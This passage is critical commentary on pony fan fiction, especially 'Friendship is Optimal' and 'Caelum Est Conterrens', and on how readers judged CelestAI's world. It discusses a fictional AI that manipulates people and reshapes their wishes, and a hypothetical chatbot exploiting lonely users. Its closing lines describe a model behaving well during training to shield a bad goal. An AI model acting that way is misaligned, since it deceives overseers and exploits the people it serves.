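In the Optimalverse stories, CelestAI turns the Earth into hardware, while in the Conversion Bureau stories, Equestria overwrites it. Equestria's physics is deadly to all earthly life, so the animals presumably die in these stories too. But Celestia also censors what humans leave behind, which CelestAI has little reason to do because any book that someone values is useful to it.

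Gwen Boik, the protagonist of "Recombinant 63", works for a programme that Luna runs to decide which human books, art and music will survive. Celestia's guidelines exclude material that supports or describes racism, sexism, nationalism, war, murder or crime. A rule against describing war would remove most history and a good deal of poetry. Books on ancient warfare get the worst treatment because Equestria's other intelligent species might learn from them, and because native ponies might come to look down on converts or fear them.

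The second reason is considerate, since converts would find it hard to make friends in a village that had read about battles like the Somme. But withholding such accounts also means that converts cannot check their own memories of what humans were like, and that their children will have only the approved version. Luna evidently has doubts, because she secretly preserves works that fall short of Celestia's standard, but even she rejects books that show the evils humans were capable of. Celestia and the Worldgovernment agreed to put accounts of the Earth's last years in a secret archive.

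Gwen shows how easily a decent person can do this job. Among the shipments she finds a top-secret journal, evidently the scientist's, with the technical details of the serum. Her first thought is to burn it before someone misuses it. The Front then searches a city full of sensors for her and the journal. Its leader has his men look for unexplained purchases of beans, since a human in hiding needs protein, but they find none because Gwen has already become a pony.

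### Machines, and a virus

Two stories from Chatoyance's anthology of alternative versions, "Brand New Universe", involve artificial intelligence. "The Pony Singularity" is about machines that turn people into machines against their will. In "Phoenix In Hooves", grey goo, a mass of self-copying machines, has consumed the entire Earth. TV Tropes gives little more detail about either story. Both appear to predate "Caelum Est Conterrens", so Chatoyance was probably combining ponies with runaway machines before CelestAI appeared.

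"The Friendship Virus", from the same anthology, has no real ponies. Bioterrorists who love the cartoon release a virus that reduces aggression in everyone and cuts men's testosterone to a third. War and most violence end, and the survivors celebrate the people responsible. The story has no dying planet or doubtful afterlife to complicate the question of whether very good results justify changing people without their consent.

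### What Chatoyance has said

Chatoyance's comments under the opening chapters of "Caelum Est Conterrens" are about Latin grammar and pause buttons, not whether an uploaded person survives. Chatoyance's statements relevant to leaving humanity behind mostly come second-hand from TV Tropes, which quotes them to criticise them.

In the best-known statement about the Conversion Bureau stories, Chatoyance writes that in them "superior beings - truly superior beings - can do things" that would be evil if a human did them. TV Tropes interprets this as permission for genocide. But the remark is explicitly about the stories, and it could have a milder meaning, that superior beings may do such things because they know what will follow, just as a surgeon may cut people open but a passer-by may not. TV Tropes also reports that Chatoyance describes Celestia as having billions of times a human's awareness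 and being able to calculate possible futures, which supports this reading.

Even so, the surgeon asks for consent first. Celestia can foresee what will follow from converting someone, but that doesn't settle whether the person's refusal should count. CelestAI also has plenty of foresight, and uses it to consume galaxies. The stories give Celestia's critics some support. "The 800 Year Promise" reveals that she once sterilised ponies by force to improve the breed. In the same novel, a dying member of the Front accuses her, and a dragon, the only character present who knows her well, thinks the accuser is right.

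Chatoyance's comment on "The Taste of Grass" is more revealing about leaving humanity behind. In the comment, as quoted by TV Tropes, people face "the greatest terror of all", which is having their prayers answered. They receive an eternal land of kindness, wise parents to rule it, and freedom from the urge to fight and conquer. This resembles the later title "Heaven is terrifying" and suggests that at least some of the unease readers feel is deliberate. TV Tropes also attributes to Chatoyance the remark that Equestria "can't rise from the ocean fast enough". That suggests Chatoyance would welcome its arrival, though the remark may only express passing frustration.

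Many readers have accused the stories of hating humanity. Krass McWriter, another Conversion Bureau author, defended the setting in the comments on Midnight Shadow's post but thought Chatoyance's works contained its most extreme examples of misanthropy. According to TV Tropes, the stories dwell on human atrocities and pass quickly over human achievements. In an author's note to "Reasonably Adamant", again reported second-hand, Chatoyance professed not to understand why most readers see misanthropy in the work. Midnight Shadow defended the stories more fully, arguing that Chatoyance's humans are both good and bad and that the converts end up more human than the native ponies.

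"Recombinant 63" supports that defence in its treatment of individual characters. The scientist is generous and curious, and comforts a grieving unicorn when nobody else does. Paige, a human who shares a flat with two converts and is waiting to convert, fries eggs late at night because she misses meat, and her friends sometimes get up and join her. Chatoyance plainly likes these people. But in the story's cosmology staying human is fatal, and the happy ending for each of them is to stop being human. Readers may find that insulting even if they see no hatred in it.

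## How rationalists and other readers have judged the fiction

While readers of the Conversion Bureau stories argued over whether Chatoyance hates humanity, Optimalverse readers have mostly argued over whether CelestAI's world would be a good place to end up. Nearly all of these Optimalverse readers were discussing Iceman's novella or the setting in general. The few responses to "Caelum Est Conterrens" itself come mainly from FimFiction readers who had just finished its opening chapters.

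### First readers of "Caelum Est Conterrens"

Most readers who commented on the first chapters of Chatoyance's novel were delighted. One reader squealed along with Síofra on her way home, then asked whether that was wrong. Another wanted a PonyPad without knowing what chaos it would bring. The same pages frightened others. One called a chapter's last sentence very scary, and another felt frightened but didn't know why.

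Two readers disagreed about why the story is frightening at a point when little has happened except that a woman, Síofra, has a new game console that speaks to her politely. One found it disturbing that the game could pronounce her name. The other asked whether this was just the lasting effect of Iceman's story, and the first guessed that it was, because that story had affected them so much. The second reader added that people start a game wanting to be entertained, so a game that speaks to them directly is only giving them what they hoped for.

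Some of the fear in these comments therefore comes from Iceman's work. Chatoyance was writing for people who already knew what CelestAI was, and could count on them to feel dread without being prompted. A newcomer might read the same chapter as a pleasant story about a tired woman and her new toy.

Readers also disagreed about where the story was heading. One who knew Chatoyance's earlier work was sure Síofra would be all right, while another guessed from the cover picture that she would regret her decision. By chapter 10 the first reader looks closer to the truth, if Lavender's contentment can be trusted. Readers had minor complaints about a slow start, a confusing jump in time and the batteries in the PonyPad's controller.

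One commenter, evidently Iceman since he calls the original story his own, said he was cautiously optimistic. He conceded that CelestAI talks to everyone in much the same way in his novella. Chatoyance went on to write a motherly CelestAI, which fixes that fault and makes the manipulation easier to believe.

These commenters had chosen to open the book, many were already fans, and none had reached the upload or the compost. Their comments are poor evidence of what readers thought of the whole novel.

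Rationalists, the community around the web forum LessWrong and the essays of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, have written very little about Chatoyance's Optimalverse fiction by name. Gwern Branwen's *MLP*, a long review of the My Little Pony cartoon, mentions "Caelum Est Conterrens" in a parenthesis as the story that followed Iceman's, but does not judge it separately. It is hard to find a verdict on it from Yudkowsky or any other well-known LessWrong writer. r/rational, a Reddit forum for fiction of this kind, may have more discussion.

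### Heaven, hell or an improvement

According to Gwern, readers of Iceman's story divided about evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a particularly horrifying dystopia. Gwern gives the typical reaction as "I think MLP:FiO would be hell, but it's better than our world today". Readers with that reaction don't fit well into either group, since they consider the story's world hell but still prefer it to ours. This account is one well-read observer's impression, not a survey.

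The TV Tropes page on readers' reactions describes the story as cosmic horror, not wish-fulfilment, and says some people needed this explained to them. It also raises the questions of what the collapse was like for the people who stayed behind and what inhabited planets had to endure as CelestAI harvested them.

The best argument for the horror reading is probably that CelestAI broke down alien species and their planets for material. Most defences of CelestAI are based only on the people inside Equestria, who are doing well. If alien lives matter as much as human ones and CelestAI destroyed many alien species, their deaths could outweigh all the contentment in the shards.

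Hardly anyone suffers inside Equestria, so it is harder to say what is horrible there. JDP, a rationalist essayist who wrote in 2025 about the meanings of "AI doom", thinks the problem is dependence. In the future that Iceman's story and similar writing describe, people live on an allowance from CelestAI and invent ever more elaborate games with its help. JDP thinks the games are largely meant to distract people from no longer having a destiny of their own. Ponies can master magic or win contests, but nothing they do will change what happens to the galaxy.

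Another LessWrong writer, who found the setting dystopian, made a different argument in a short dialogue. A man refuses to let an AI destroy his brain, so it scans him harmlessly and starts a copy in a simulation. A week later it wants to use his body as raw material. The copy would gain ages of extra happiness from this and is begging him to agree, and the man did, after all, sign up for uploading. Throughout, the AI obeys the man's explicit orders and tries to satisfy his values, but it now counts the copy's values as his, and the copy wants him dead.

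CelestAI faces a milder form of this problem with everyone, because people want different things at different times. Lars would have refused the alteration on his first day as a pony, but he asked for it a month later. An instruction to satisfy his values does not specify which preference to follow, and CelestAI itself brought about the later one.

The case for calling Equestria a utopia starts with how good its residents' lives are. They don't age or die in accidents, and those who value difficulty and achievement get both. A critic who thinks something is missing has to name it. If the residents want it, CelestAI will try to provide it, unless it requires hands, which ponies lack. If they don't want it, the critic has to explain why they should. This is a strong argument, and vague unease doesn't answer it. But it is weaker than it looks, because CelestAI can change what residents want,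 so their lack of complaints proves less than it would elsewhere.

The cartoon also makes the utopian reading more attractive. Gwern's *MLP* argues that the show depicts a utopia people would actually want to live in, largely because its characters make progress. Rarity opens several shops, and Fluttershy learns to cope with her social anxiety and founds an animal refuge. Fans bring their affection for that world to Iceman's story. But in a shard, CelestAI can set each obstacle to suit the pony who will get past it, whereas nobody in the show gives Fluttershy her anxiety so that she can enjoy overcoming it. Some people would think less of a success if they knew it had been arranged this way, though others happily play video games on those terms.

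A reader can think Equestria is a bad world and still prefer it to one in which everybody dies. A LessWrong commenter defended the ending by arguing, roughly, that much of what people value survives and many of them seem satisfied. The commenter would choose that world over the present one, though this did not mean it was the best possible world.

The comparison is reasonable, but it treats the present world as fixed, when people can still improve it. Once CelestAI has removed its rivals, nobody can improve on its world, so choosing Equestria also means giving up every better future. A dying person has good reason to accept that, much more than a healthy twenty-year-old does.

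CelestAI looks better when readers compare it with what other AIs might do. The Eldraeverse post likens Hanna's result to reaching the moon from a backyard. Its author's fiction includes a benevolent superintelligence, the Transcend, which would supply friendship and ponies to anyone whose values called for them, but under ethical constraints and stricter rules on consent. On this view, the ponies are not the main problem, and far fewer readers would be horrified if people could really refuse Equestria and the aliens were still alive.

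It would still horrify those who believe that uploading kills people. Some commenters on Iceman's story held that view, and the Eldraeverse author too quickly dismisses their worry as "wibbling". If they are right, CelestAI has killed nearly everyone on Earth and replaced them with happy copies, whose happiness doesn't benefit the dead. Much of the disagreement between the utopian and horrified readers is probably about whether uploading kills people, and they would have to settle that before comparing the two worlds made sense.

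### Friends made to order

Eldraeverse objects to creating minds to satisfy other minds, and this objection would remain even if uploading were perfectly safe. JDP describes the created ponies as full people who exist solely to be the perfect cast for someone else's life, and whose moral worth is comparable to that of the uploaded humans.

JDP also has a theory about why CelestAI creates these friends. It could keep every emigrant company itself, but most people would come to resent living forever beside someone better than them at everything. Friends who seem to be their equals let them forget about it. If so, CelestAI creates these friends partly to protect the emigrants' pride.

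It is hard to say who has been wronged. The created ponies are generally happy, and Iceman has said that CelestAI gives their values equal weight. They can't complain that they would have been better off otherwise, because they would never have existed without a gap in somebody's life to fill. Human parents sometimes have children for company or for help on the farm, and most people don't think this alone wrongs the child.

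But a farmer's daughter may turn out to hate farming, and she can leave. CelestAI could create friends who were just as likely to drift away, but it has little reason to unless the emigrant values that uncertainty. The created ponies in Chatoyance's fiction vary in how independent they are. Limeade has a boyfriend and her own plans for the evening, while Thunder Steed's happiness seems to depend on Lavender.

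The objection is most persuasive when the original wish is a nasty one. If an emigrant enjoys humiliating people and CelestAI creates a companion who enjoys being humiliated, both are satisfied, and nothing has gone wrong by the standard of Hanna's goal. Anyone who thinks something has gone wrong must believe that other things matter besides whether people get what they value. That reader would probably reject Equestria as a utopia even if nobody in it wanted to leave.

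### The story as a forecast

Readers on LessWrong, where Iceman had found help with editing, later discussed whether "Friendship is Optimal" would make a good introduction to the risks of AI. One worried that people who didn't care for the cartoon would miss what made the story's future inspiring or fun. Another thought the ponies were an advantage, because they are strange enough that the story reads as someone else's wish-fulfilment. Newcomers can watch other people accept CelestAI's offer and see what is wrong with it, which might be harder if the offer were the life they most wanted themselves.

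Iceman's novella seems to have led some readers to worry about AI. *Noosphere89's Shortform* passes on an observation by JDP and another LessWrong writer, TurnTrout, that a major influx of people with that worry came from two works of fan fiction, the novella and Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. This is an insider's impression and isn't based on a count. Noosphere89 also thinks that a lot of writing about AI doom is built like good fan fiction. If so, readers have reason to be careful with it, because in a well-made story each event seems to follow from the last whether or not it would be likely in real life.

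JDP is more concerned about what the story makes people want. JDP calls it nominally a horror story but says its main effect is to make readers long for its pony heaven. JDP also says that, together with other rationalist writing, it encourages the belief that AI must lead to heaven or hell because nothing in between can last. Gwern reports that about half of the readers were horrified, which suggests that JDP exaggerates. But the typical reader in Gwern's account called the place hell and still preferred it to the present, which is close to the effect JDP describes.

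In November 2023, Iceman retracted the story as a forecast. According to JDP's summary, he argued that large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, work "nothing like" CelestAI. They learn human values from text, and they don't have utility functions (fixed measures of how good each outcome is, which a system tries to maximize) of the kind Yudkowsky's theories predicted. Hanna's sentence gives CelestAI a utility function, but developers of language models don't write goals this way.

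The retraction fits a standard of evidence that Iceman has defended elsewhere. In *All of iceman's Comments + Replies*, he applies a slogan from computer security that amounts to "show a working attack or go away". He says the few demonstrations of Rowhammer, a hardware flaw, are slow and impractical, so people don't really worry about it. But Meltdown, another hardware flaw, came with a demonstration that read passwords out of another program, and he understands that Intel took the problem seriously only because of demonstrations like this. By that standard, a novella is no evidence of danger, however plausible its plot.

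JDP called the retraction premature but shared several of the doubts behind it. JDP doubts that the first human-level AIs will be single-minded maximisers, partly because separately trained models represent the world in similar ways. This makes utterly alien minds seem less likely. A lack of computing power has also held AI back more than a lack of clever design, which makes Hanna, who builds a superintelligence at a game studio largely through her own brilliance, one of the more dated parts of the story.

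Iceman's point about learning values from text is important, but it doesn't resolve the story's main problem. CelestAI also understands human values, yet its goal leaves out most of morality. A language model may understand kindness from reading about it, so its developers don't have to define kindness by hand, but whether it acts kindly also depends on what they reward in later training. An AI also wouldn't need a utility function to treat people as CelestAI treats Lars. If a company trained a chatbot only to keep its customers, the chatbot could learn to make its offers when they were lonely or drunk.

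Iceman's argument also left little room for hidden goals, but Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, writes that AI agents often pursue goals their operators did not intend. That claim is general, and an agent can pursue the wrong goal openly. A model that could tell it was in training might also behave well to keep a bad goal from being trained away, which would be much harder to notice.
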